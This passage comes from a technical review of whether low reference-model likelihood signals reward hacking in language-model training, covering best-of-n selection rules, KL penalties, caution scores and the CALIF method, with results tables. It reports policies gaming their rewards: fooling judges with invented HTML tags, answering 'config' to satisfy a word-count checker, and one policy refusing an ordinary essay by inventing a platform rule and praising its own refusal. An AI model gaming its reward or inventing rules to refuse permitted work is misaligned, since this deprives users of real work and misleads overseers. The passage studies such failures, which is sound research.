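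A long, correct solution can therefore have a much higher total log-ratio than the short praise in the kettle example, which had 39 nats in ten tokens. The lower limit for the solution is only 0.03 nats per token when averaged over the whole response. Log k measures how unlikely the base model was to solve the problem at all, so it is not a safe threshold for the log-ratio of one particular solution.

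#### Evidence for new strategies

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a small test in which they knew everything the base model had seen. They trained a model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. Reducing the hardest strings one step at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to combine steps.

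On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of the 16 problems per level in 1,024 attempts per problem. Its average success rate at each level was therefore below about 1 in 5,500, with 95% confidence. After reinforcement learning, the model solved some of these problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at single steps, and only much later began to use valid shortcuts that merged several steps into one.

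The automatic check covered only the format and the final letter, so a shortcut that broke the rewriting rules could also earn the reward, which makes it an exploit in the ordinary sense. The base model's training data contained neither valid nor invalid shortcuts, so both were probably unlikely under that model. The researchers could tell them apart only because they could check each step against the known rules.

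One study compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Most of the new shortcuts were eventually valid under GRPO, but most were invalid under rejection fine-tuning, because the model copied everything in a successful attempt, including steps that broke the rules. A marker that flagged unfamiliar steps would therefore mostly flag improvements under GRPO and exploits under rejection fine-tuning, even with the same reference policy and reward.

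The finding also held for a larger model on a different task. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logical circuits one step at a time, then trained it with GRPO. At four levels where single-step solutions were too long, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut. The starting model rarely solved any of the circuits in 1,024 attempts.

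Results from image generation fall between the two views. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts out of 398 that the trained model solved but the base model did not solve in 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of those 20.

#### Why most gains may stay close to home

GRPO trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same prompt. If all of them fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt because there is no success to compare with the failures. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 0.3% chance of turning up in a group of 32 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies groups without a success as the reason standard training often leaves pass@k unchanged at large k. Its method finds problems slightly too hard for the model and adds small hints from a teacher model so that some attempts succeed.

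This gives the marker's defenders a good reply to the objection. If most gains come from answers that the base model already gives fairly often, improvements are only mildly unlikely as a group, and an extremely unlikely kind of response is still suspicious. But training also can't reinforce an exploit until the policy happens to produce one, so exploits that start out fairly common will be only mildly unlikely too. Long training can lead in stages to improvements or exploits that are less likely under the base model, as it did with the shortcuts, because each new habit makes the next one easier to reach.

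### Three kinds of improvement

#### Better wording

Some improvements are clearer or better organised versions of what the reference policy already writes. Best-of-n sampling limits how often the marker wrongly flags them. If 0.1% of reference samples fall below the threshold, the best of 16 samples falls below it at most 16 times as often, or 1.6% of the time. If 10% of the selected responses are exploits, the marker flags at most 1.6%/0.9, or about 1.8%, of the improvements.

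The limit also restricts the hit rate. The marker flags at most 1.6% of selected responses, so it can catch at most 16% of the exploits. A strict threshold is therefore most useful when exploits are rare and very unusual.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and small changes in style can add up over a long response. Someone using the marker could set the threshold using responses from the optimised policy that people have already judged good, so that the new style counts as normal. This requires labelling some responses, but far fewer than all of them.

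#### New reasoning strategies

A valid new strategy is the hardest case for the marker. Like an invalid shortcut, it may be very unlikely under the reference policy and depend on a few decisive tokens. The false-positive rate could then approach the rate in the bottom row of the earlier table, where a flag gives a reviewer almost no information.

Being able to check the work helps most here. Lean can verify a complete proof, and Abdulsalam and colleagues could verify each rewriting step. A reviewer of an ordinary mathematical argument or a computer program could start reading at the least likely passages, without treating them as evidence of an exploit.

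#### Missing knowledge

An answer can also depend on a fact that the reference policy doesn't know. Suppose the correct answer includes a ten-digit catalogue number, and the reference policy gives each digit a probability of one in ten. The number contributes −23 nats to the reference log-likelihood. A made-up number that fools the reward model contributes the same amount, so neither the total nor the least likely token distinguishes the true answer from the false one.

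Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts is unlikely to find such a number, but other methods can supply it, such as distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning alone. If distillation comes before reinforcement learning, the distilled model should serve as the reference policy, because scoring against the original model would flag much of what was learned from the stronger model.

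Search tools raise a similar problem that is easier to solve. If the model copied the catalogue number from a web page, the reference policy should have that page in its context when it scores the answer. It can then predict the digits, so the number no longer looks unlikely.

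## Tests as a selection rule and as a detector

One way to test whether low reference likelihood marks exploits is to penalize it in best-of-n sampling, subtracting the penalty from each response's proxy reward before picking a winner. If low likelihood does mark exploits, the winners should include fewer of them and have higher gold rewards than the winners of plain best-of-n. Most of the experimental evidence comes from such selection rules rather than from attempts to detect exploits directly.

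### KL-regularised best-of-n

The simplest such rule, KL-regularised best-of-n, picks the candidate with the highest value of

r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x)

The log-likelihood is the sum over tokens. Setting β to zero gives plain best-of-n, while a very large β selects the most probable candidate regardless of its reward.

A worst-case argument supports the rule. It assumes an adversary can inflate the proxy reward of each response y by Δ(y), as long as the average of exp(Δ/β) over reference samples is at most 1. One response contributes π_ref(y|x) · exp(Δ(y)/β) to that average, so the adversary can inflate its reward by at most −β log π_ref(y|x). Subtracting this maximum from the proxy reward gives the score above, which is therefore the lowest true reward the response could have. The subtraction is largest for rare responses. Like the earlier bound on squared error, however, this limit applies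 to single strings, and nearly every long string is rare.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on 128 responses per prompt from a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. The prompts were 805 general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset and 1,000 each from the Harmlessness and Helpfulness parts of an Anthropic preference dataset. Each of five reward models served in turn as the proxy, and a sixth, Eurus-RM-7B, served as the gold reward. For each combination of proxy and dataset, the researchers tried values of β from 0.0001 to 20 on separate prompts and kept the best value.

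The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model rated the rule's choice higher than plain best-of-n's choice, with each tie counted as half. The "random" columns give the same percentage for a response picked at random.

| Proxy reward model | AlpacaFarm, KL rule | AlpacaFarm, random | Harmlessness, KL rule | Harmlessness, random | Helpfulness, KL rule | Helpfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
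| OASST | 47.7 | 20.5 | 48.2 | 26.7 | 44.9 | 23.6 |
| SHP-Large | 26.4 | 30.3 | 46.9 | 52.7 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| SHP-XL | 26.2 | 29.4 | 40.4 | 46.3 | 13.9 | 15.1 |
| PairRM | 50.0 | 27.1 | 50.0 | 28.0 | 50.0 | 23.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 3.0 | 47.4 | 7.1 | 50.0 | 0.8 |

The KL rule never beat plain best-of-n. With the two SHP models, it did worse than a random choice on every dataset. In all 15 combinations, the best β was 0.0001, the smallest value on the grid. This suggests that an even weaker penalty would have done better. Jinnai and colleagues had earlier found a marginal improvement from the same rule, so at best the rule seems to make little difference.

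The result for SHP-Large on Harmlessness is the strongest evidence against the marker. That proxy's rank correlation with the gold model was only 0.09, and plain best-of-n lost to a random choice. A marker of exploits therefore had plenty of room to improve selection, but the KL rule still won only 46.9% of the time.

### Why the penalty failed

Length explains much of the failure. Ichihara and colleagues found correlations of −0.85 to −0.92 between a response's length and its reference probability. If these are ordinary linear correlations, length accounts for 73% to 85% of the variation in the penalty. The rule therefore largely selected for short answers.

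Reference probability also correlated only weakly with quality as measured by the gold reward (−0.22 on AlpacaFarm, 0.09 on Harmlessness and −0.10 on Helpfulness). These correlations cover all candidates, while the marker only has to work among those with high proxy rewards. Still, they give no reason to expect that favouring likely responses would help.

The size of the penalty made the problem worse. In the example about Broadway actors, the summed log-likelihoods of 128 ordinary responses had a standard deviation of 1,039. Multiplying by 0.0001 gives a standard deviation of 0.10 in the final score and a gap of 0.52 between the most and least likely responses. If the reward model's scores run from 0 to 1, a penalty of this size could easily decide which response is selected.

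Differences in scale would also explain why results varied so much by proxy. When Ichihara and colleagues tuned a length penalty on AlpacaFarm, the best strength was 20 for OASST and PairRM but 0.5 or less for the SHP models. The SHP scores probably vary over a much narrower range, so the same likelihood penalty would outweigh them. The 50.0% win rate with PairRM on every dataset suggests that the penalty almost never changed the choice.

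The rule also counts likelihood twice. The candidates are samples from the reference policy, so common kinds of response already appear more often among them. Picking a candidate with probability proportional to exp(r/β) would approximate π*, the optimal policy under the KL penalty, without computing any likelihoods. Multiplying that weight by π_ref(y|x) changes the target distribution to one proportional to π_ref(y|x)² exp(r/β), which favours likely responses more than π* does.

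Ichihara and colleagues tested a randomised rule that does this multiplication. Unlike the deterministic rule, it has a formal worst-case guarantee, but its win rate was lower in all 15 combinations, ranging from 1.4% to 42.3%. They suggest that the reward models' actual errors may have been larger than the guarantee allows, but did not check this.

### A good detector can make a poor penalty

These results count against summed reference likelihood as a penalty. They are weaker evidence against the marker, because a penalty has to trade likelihood against reward and a detector doesn't. Suppose a prompt has three candidates:

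| | Exploit | Genuine improvement | Short, dull answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Summed reference log-likelihood | −120 | −100 | −10 |
| Score with β = 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Score with β = 0.004 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Score with β = 0.01 | −0.30 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

The exploit is less likely than the improvement, so a detector applied only to the two high-scoring responses would rank them correctly. The penalty selects the improvement only when β is between about 0.0025 and 0.0061. It selects the exploit when β is lower and the dull answer when β is higher. The right range differs from prompt to prompt, but the experiment used one β for a whole dataset.

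Ichihara and colleagues did not try a per-token version, which would have removed most of the preference for short answers. They also did not compare each response's likelihood with that of other responses to the same prompt, or with the reference policy's entropy. Any of these corrections might have changed the result.

Best-of-128 also produces few unlikely exploits for the marker to detect, because every candidate is an ordinary sample from the reference policy. A kind of exploit that the policy produces once in 1,000 attempts has only a 12% chance of appearing among 128 samples. Reinforcement learning can make such an exploit common, so likelihood might be more informative for policies trained that way.

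### Closeness to other samples

Jinnai and colleagues designed an alternative called MBR-BoN, which rewards a candidate for resembling the others in meaning. It picks the candidate with the highest value of

r(x, y) + β · (average similarity between y and the sampled responses)

The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. "MBR" stands for minimum Bayes risk, an older method that uses the similarity term alone. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of candidates, n, and reaches 8,128 for 128 candidates.

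Both this rule and the KL rule are meant to keep the chosen response close to the reference policy, but they measure closeness differently. As described earlier, log-probability hardly correlated with a response's distance from the centre of its group, while average similarity tracked that distance well.

Ichihara and colleagues ran MBR-BoN on the same samples as the KL rule. On AlpacaFarm, its win rates against plain best-of-n were 50.6%, 50.2%, 49.0%, 50.7% and 49.9%, in the same order as in the earlier table. Its largest gains were on Harmlessness, where it won 62.2% of the time with SHP-Large and 57.1% with SHP-XL. On Helpfulness, its win rates ranged from 49.9% to 52.5%.

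Most of these differences from 50% could be sampling noise. The standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.8 points for 805 prompts and 1.6 for 1,000, though frequent ties would make it smaller. The two large gains are clearly real, but they came with proxies that were nearly useless on that dataset. With SHP-Large, similarity won 57.4% of the time without using the proxy.

Jinnai and colleagues found the same dependence on the proxy when they trained their own reward models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons, using a larger model as the gold standard. MBR-BoN helped most when there were many samples and the proxy was inaccurate. With the proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons, it did about as well as plain best-of-n. MBR-BoN also needs some gold judgements to set β, although ten prompts were enough to find a value close to the best.

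If these results carry over to detection, a difference in meaning from the other samples may be a better sign of an exploit than low likelihood. But a high win rate doesn't show that the rejected responses were exploits. When the reward model is poor, resembling the other samples could be a sign of quality, just as the most common answer to an arithmetic problem is often right.

### The length rule

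Ichihara and colleagues also tried a rule that uses no likelihoods or embeddings. It picks the candidate with the highest value of

r(x, y) − β/T

where T is the number of tokens. At β = 20 a 20-token answer loses 1 point and a 200-token answer loses 0.1, so the rule penalises short answers. The KL rule does roughly the reverse.

The length rule won 50.1% to 52.0% of comparisons on AlpacaFarm, 50.0% to 54.8% on Harmlessness and 49.9% to 52.7% on Helpfulness. It did better than the KL rule in 13 of the 15 combinations and tied in the other two, both with PairRM.

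This is probably because the best of the high-scoring responses tended to be long. Among the five candidates that OASST scored highest for each prompt, the average correlation between length and gold reward was 0.27 on AlpacaFarm, compared with 0.11 among all 128 candidates. On Helpfulness, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.07. The SHP models showed no such increase on those two datasets.

This matters for the marker because it has to work among high-scoring responses. Longer responses are less likely, and with OASST the longer ones in the top five were usually better. Low summed likelihood may therefore have tended to mark the better responses there, which would give an AUROC below 50%. The correlations make this plausible but don't prove it, because likelihood could still carry some information after controlling for length. The gold reward is also a learned model and may overrate long answers.

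### Rules from theory

Two other rules come from the bounds on reward-model error discussed earlier. Huang and colleagues proposed the first in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* It replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, so the policy maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

A Lagrange multiplier λ gives the optimum as before:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = max( 0, (r(x, y) − λ) / 2β )

Under the KL penalty, a response's probability ratio grows exponentially with its reward. Here it grows linearly above the threshold λ, so a response with an extremely high score gains much less. If one response scores 10 points above the threshold and another scores 5, the first gets twice the second's ratio. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would get about 148 times the second's ratio.

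According to Sriraman and Block, the χ² rule gives the best guarantee on average true reward when the reward model has a small squared error on reference samples, and its performance doesn't fall as n grows. They also report that in practice, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly outperformed it, by giving better results or needing fewer samples. This comparison assumes that developers can choose n well, which requires some gold judgements.

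Sriraman and Block propose a rule of their own, designed for win rates instead of average rewards. They penalise the E_M divergence, which counts only the part of each probability ratio that exceeds a limit M:

E_M(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[ max( 0, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − M ) ]

With a strong enough penalty, the best policy samples from the reference policy but keeps only responses whose proxy rewards are in the top 1/M. In practice, a program draws n responses and picks one at random from the n/M with the highest proxy rewards, for example from the top 32 of 512 when M = 16. This policy is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M, derived by a different argument.

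The advantage is that n no longer controls how hard the rule optimises. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards disagree on 1% of pairs of reference samples. If no response becomes more than M = 16 times as likely, the proxy win rate can differ from the gold win rate by at most 16 percentage points (16 × 1%). Plain best-of-512 can make a response up to 512 times as likely, so the same calculation gives no useful limit. Drawing more samples at M = 16 makes the rule more precise without loosening the 16-point limit. Sriraman and Block still expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where steady improvement with n isn't essential, because M also needs tuning.

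Like plain best-of-n, both rules choose by proxy reward alone and don't compute the likelihood of a response. They therefore limit the damage from exploits only by optimising less aggressively. Their success or failure in experiments is no evidence about whether low reference likelihood marks reward hacking.

### Unfamiliarity to the reward model

A newer approach measures how unfamiliar a response is to the reward model instead of the language model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on ordinary responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a response. The network predicts well on responses similar to its training examples, and its errors should be larger on unusual ones. They use the squared error, which they call caution, as a penalty on the proxy reward.

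They tested it on up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with OASST as the proxy reward and the correctness of the final answer as the gold reward. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school math questions), MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K training problems. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at the best n and at n = 512.

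| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward and caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

With the reward alone, accuracy fell as n grew, and it nearly collapsed on BigBench-Hard. Caution prevented most of the drop on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, caution worked best without the reward.

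The kind of unfamiliarity being measured made a large difference. Yu and colleagues also trained a predictor to match a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model. At the penalty strength that worked best for caution, it reached 74.9% on GSM8K with 512 samples, compared with 81.0% for the predictor that matched the reward model. A larger predictor that matched the reward model more closely did worse than a small one, and they think this was because it also predicted unfamiliar responses too well. A reference policy trained on a very wide range of text might have a similar weakness if it gives fairly high likelihood to text that is unfamiliar to the reward model.

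Part of the gain seems to come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number on a marked line. One wrong answer to a problem about laundry had four numbered steps but omitted that line, and it received the highest reward of 1,000 responses. Adding caution moved it down to 996th and moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer to another problem from 976th to first. A simple program could have detected the missing line, so the results may not apply to exploits with ordinary formatting.

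Yu and colleagues compared caution with the χ² rule and two other ways of softening best-of-n, but not with reference likelihood or perplexity. A likelihood score might have caught some of the same responses. If the language model usually ends with the marked line, it assigns a low probability to stopping without it. But that low probability falls on the single token that ends the text, so averaging over the response would hide it.

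#### A model in which likelihood does worse

The mathematical analysis in *From Curiosity to Caution* helps explain how caution could beat likelihood. It represents each response as a list of features drawn from a normal distribution. True quality depends on some of these features. The reward model weights those correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones.

Let s be the spread of the irrelevant part of the proxy reward divided by the spread of the true part. For any n, best-of-n then achieves 1/√(1 + s²) of the true reward it would achieve with a perfect reward model, or 71% when s = 1. Caution removes almost all of the shortfall as n grows, because the predictor learns only the features that matter and makes errors on the rest. This theoretical model is very simple, and unlike in the experiments, best-of-n never gets worse with more samples.

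In the same model, the negative log-likelihood of a response is half its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, plus a constant. This distance measures how far a point is from the centre of a distribution, relative to the spread in that direction. If the relevant and irrelevant features vary independently, a response loses 4.5 nats of log-likelihood whether it is three standard deviations above average in true quality or three standard deviations out in an irrelevant direction. Likelihood therefore penalises an excellent answer as much as an equally unusual exploit, while caution penalises only the exploit.

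Caution has this advantage only if its predictor learns which features matter. Real responses vary in both relevant and irrelevant features, so a predictor trained on ordinary samples might learn the irrelevant ones too.

### Detecting policies and responses

A selection rule doesn't require classifying any particular response as an exploit. Polynomaly, the best-known detection task for reward hacking, does require classification, but of whole policies. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built it from simulations of traffic and COVID response in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. A detector receives a trusted policy with moderate performance and an unknown policy, and must determine whether the unknown one is hacking its reward. The baseline detectors compare the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action.

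The traffic simulation shows why such a comparison might work. The controlled car has to merge onto a busy motorway, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Policies with small neural networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks learn to stop the car on the slip road. This keeps the motorway traffic moving and raises the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never get anywhere. Pan and colleagues saw abrupt changes like this one in several tests as the network grew, so a developer watching the trend would have had little warning.

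Judging a policy is easier in some ways than judging a single response. A policy detector can average over many situations, which reduces the effect of any one odd choice, and it can use the probabilities of all possible actions. A per-sample marker for language models can use only one finished response, in which the reward hack may take up three tokens out of 500.

Genuine improvements cause the same difficulty in both cases. The trusted policy is only moderately good, so a better one must also act differently. In an Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving with as few shots as possible and used the game score as the true reward. Larger agents generally manoeuvred better and lived longer, which also raised their game scores. A detector that flagged every large departure from a smaller agent's behaviour could count this improvement as a hack. A detector for this task therefore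 needs few false alarms on harmless policies as well as a high hit rate.

InfoRM, a method for training reward models, also measures how much of an outlier each response is. A 2025 version uses the Mahalanobis distance between a response and ordinary responses in the reward model's internal representation. Rewording an answer should change this distance less than it changes token likelihood, as long as the reward model represents both versions similarly. But the distance can also be large for unusually good responses, so outliers need to be checked for genuine improvement before they count as detected exploits.

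None of these experiments gives an AUROC for reference likelihood on labelled exploits from a language model. The closest figure, implied by Dai and colleagues' results, is an AUROC of about 60% for predicting the proxy's mistakes from a response's likelihood under the reward model's training data.

The data from Yu and colleagues would make a direct test easy to run. For each problem, someone could take the 20 responses with the highest proxy rewards out of 512 and label the wrong ones as exploits and the correct ones as improvements. Token probabilities could be computed with the language model that generated the responses. Computing the AUROC separately for each problem would stop hard problems from distorting the result, and testing proxy reward, length and caution score on the same responses would show whether likelihood adds information beyond them. Because the candidates are all samples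 from the reference policy, the test would still provide little evidence about the very rare exploits that reinforcement learning can make common.

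## Using reference likelihood during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a very rare exploit common, so it is a harder test of reference likelihood than best-of-n sampling is. Using the score during training also takes little extra compute, because a run with a KL penalty already computes reference probabilities for every response.

### The KL penalty as a charge on each response

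KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so penalising it means charging each response for its own log-ratio. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the reward that training maximises as

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

In the kettle example, the praise had a log-ratio of 39.1 and the explanation 6.6. With β = 0.1, the praise loses 3.9 points and the explanation 0.7, so the praise must have a proxy reward about 3.25 points higher to end up with the higher total. With β = 0.001, the proxy reward needs to be only about 0.03 points higher. The penalty acts as a graded flag on every sample, but a high enough proxy reward can outweigh it.

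The penalty depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, not on how rare the response was originally. At the start of training, the trained and reference policies are identical and every log-ratio is zero, so an exploit isn't penalized the first time it appears, however unlikely it was. The penalty becomes large only as training makes the exploit common. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so if all the sampled responses are exploits with similar log-ratios, their penalties cancel. The penalty therefore has little effect on a policy that has already switched completely to an exploit.

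The penalty's effect also depends on how it is implemented. Usually, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each token is penalized for its own log-ratio, and the reward model's score is added at the end of the response. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes a token-level penalty, which counts only a token's own log-ratio against it, from a sequence-level penalty, which also counts the log-ratios of all later tokens. If a harmless opening phrase leads into an exploit, only the sequence-level penalty discourages the opening phrase. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss instead of the reward can even remove the penalty, since Shah and colleagues show that its average gradient is then zero.

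GRPO usually puts the k3 estimator in the loss, and its gradient pushes down a sampled token with strength β(1 − π_ref/π), where π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the current and reference policies. The strength is 0.95β for a token that has become 20 times as likely and can never exceed β, so a token that has become a million times as likely gets almost the same push. A penalty on the log-ratio would instead grow from 3.0β at 20 times to 13.8β at a million times.

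### KL penalties and model judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting a model that judges its responses (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). Their gold standard was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller models as judges to predict those scores and used the predictions as proxy rewards. The largest of these judges that scored without reasoning first had 14 billion parameters and agreed closely with the gold standard on ordinary responses, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

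The researchers used this judge to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies hacked their reward in a similar way at every weight.

One possible reason is that the penalty was too weak. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within each group of responses to a prompt. At a penalty weight of 0.1, scoring one standard deviation higher can offset roughly 10 nats of log-ratio, and at 0.001 it can offset 1,000. The experiment also doesn't show that the log-ratio failed to identify the exploits, which may have had the highest log-ratios in every batch and still scored high enough to outweigh the penalty. Liu and colleagues measured the policies' average scores, not how the penalty varied between good and bad responses.

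A KL penalty did help in a similar experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with another small model as the judge. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty made less difference (24.2% against 20.7%). The policies trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The original model would presumably almost never write such text, so the KL penalty on these exploits should have been large.

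Liu and colleagues also trained policies with judges that reason before giving a score, this time without a KL penalty. The gold standard's scores rose throughout training. But when asked for a 350-word essay about personal habits, one policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold standard gave this response 9 out of 9. The researchers read more than 100 of this policy's responses, and all of them used the same strategy.

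Refusing to write an ordinary essay is probably very unlikely under the original model, so reference likelihood might well flag it. A test that used gpt-oss-120b for its gold labels would count that correct flag as a false positive.

### Constraints that a program can check

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) makes reference likelihood part of the reward. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* for prompts that combine a request with constraints. For example, a user might ask for definitions of four musical forms and require a particular symbol in place of bullet points. A program can check for the symbol, but not whether the definitions are good.

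Even leading models sometimes meet the constraint and neglect the request. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request, and a panel of model judges scored its answer 9.33 out of 10. When they also required the answer to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. That answer passed the checking program but scored 2.00 for quality.

Training on the program's verdict can reinforce this behaviour. After such training, one model met the musical constraint by naming the four forms without defining them. When asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, it answered only "config".

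#### Why CALIF scores the response without the constraint

Write x for the request, c for the constraints and y for the response. Bayes' rule gives

log p(y|x, c) = log p(c|y, x) + log p(y|x) − log p(c|x)

The last term is the same for every response. The first term on the right is higher for responses that meet the constraints, and the checking program is used as a substitute for it. The second term is higher for responses that are natural answers to the request, and ordinary training omits it. Yoon and colleagues add it by removing the constraints from the prompt and computing the response's log-likelihood under the reference policy. For example, the word "config" is a very strange reply to someone who has only asked for an explanation, though it may be plausible if they have also forbidden repetition.

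This score differs from the usual reference log-likelihood, which uses the whole prompt. It can also produce false positives of its own, because a good answer may have low likelihood once the constraint that explains its form is removed from the prompt.

CALIF averages the log-likelihood over tokens, although Bayes' rule calls for the sum, so repetition can raise the score.

#### Two bounds and three rewards

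Before training, the reference policy writes two responses to each prompt, one given the request and its constraints and the other given the request alone. CALIF then scores both under the request alone. The score of the constrained response is the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the score of the unconstrained response is the upper bound, ℓ₁. The lower bound allows for some of the oddness that constraints cause, because the constrained response was also written to meet them. The upper bound represents a natural answer, assuming the reference policy already handles the request well.

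During training, a response with average log-likelihood ℓ receives

- the share of constraints it meets, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- the same share plus a bonus α, if ℓ lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the response meets at least one constraint
- zero, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, CALIF gives no bonus. It gives the ordinary reward up to ℓ₁ and no reward above it.

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.6, ℓ₁ is −0.9 and α is 0.1, the value in the main experiments. Three responses that each meet a single constraint, with scores of −5.0, −1.2 and −0.4, earn rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 0, respectively. CALIF therefore penalizes text that is too predictable much more than text that is too unlikely. A very unlikely exploit loses only the bonus and still earns more than an honest answer that misses the constraint.

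Such a small bonus can matter because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If all eight responses in a group meet the constraint and four receive the bonus, the usual rescaling gives those four +1 and the others −1, whatever the value of α. This may explain why CALIF preserved quality at every α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

#### Results for a small model

The researchers trained five model configurations with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on a benchmark called IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 10. They ran the most detailed comparison on Qwen3-1.7B:

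| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Reference log-likelihood per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checking program only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct bonus for likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
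| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the checking program alone, constraint satisfaction nearly doubled, while quality and reference likelihood both fell sharply. This pattern would be expected if low reference likelihood marks reward hacking.

The direct bonus produced the opposite failure, which Yoon and colleagues call likelihood inflation. It added α times the exponential of the average log-likelihood to the reward of any response that met a constraint. An average of −1.50 nats per token gives a bonus of 0.022, and −0.68 gives 0.051. This difference of less than 0.03 points was enough for the model to learn to write long, repetitive answers, and quality fell even lower than under ordinary training. Only 18% of the two-token sequences in its answers were unique, compared with 71% before training.

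Reward hacking came with low likelihood when training ignored likelihood, but with high likelihood when training rewarded it. Across the six rows, quality is highest near the original model's likelihood and falls off in both directions. A marker that flags only unlikely text would miss the repetitive answers if it used the per-token average, because by that measure they are more likely than the original model's own answers. Their summed log-likelihood is lower, at roughly −1,140 nats against −730 for the original model's answers, estimated by multiplying average length by average score.

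The runs with one bound removed provide the best evidence for a lower threshold. Without the lower bound, quality was 2.16, the same as under ordinary training. Restoring it raised quality to 4.01, so withholding a small bonus from unlikely responses was enough to keep the model from gradually shifting to bad ones. Removing the upper bound reduced quality less, to 3.51, and made answers longer. The exact position of the bounds mattered little. Yoon and colleagues sampled eight responses of each kind and moved both bounds inwards or outwards to the ends of their 95% confidence intervals, and quality stayed between 4.00 and 4.04.

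#### What CALIF gives up

Constraint satisfaction rose by 6.56 points under CALIF and by 19.22 under ordinary training. Some of ordinary training's extra gain had no value, because it came from answers like "config". Across all five configurations, when training turned a failed constraint into a passed one, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points under ordinary training and 0.28 under CALIF.

CALIF may also discourage some good answers. A small model often fails its constraints before training, and a response that ignores an awkward constraint lacks the wording that the constraint requires. Such a response sets the lower bound on likelihood too high for an honest answer that complies.

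A stronger KL penalty gave a worse tradeoff between quality and constraint satisfaction than CALIF. Yoon and colleagues trained with the checking program alone and raised the KL weight in steps from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, quality returned to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was only 23.00, less than a point above the original model. The KL penalty compares the two policies on the full prompt, so it discourages every change, including those needed to meet the constraints. CALIF improved constraint satisfaction and largely preserved quality even without a KL penalty.

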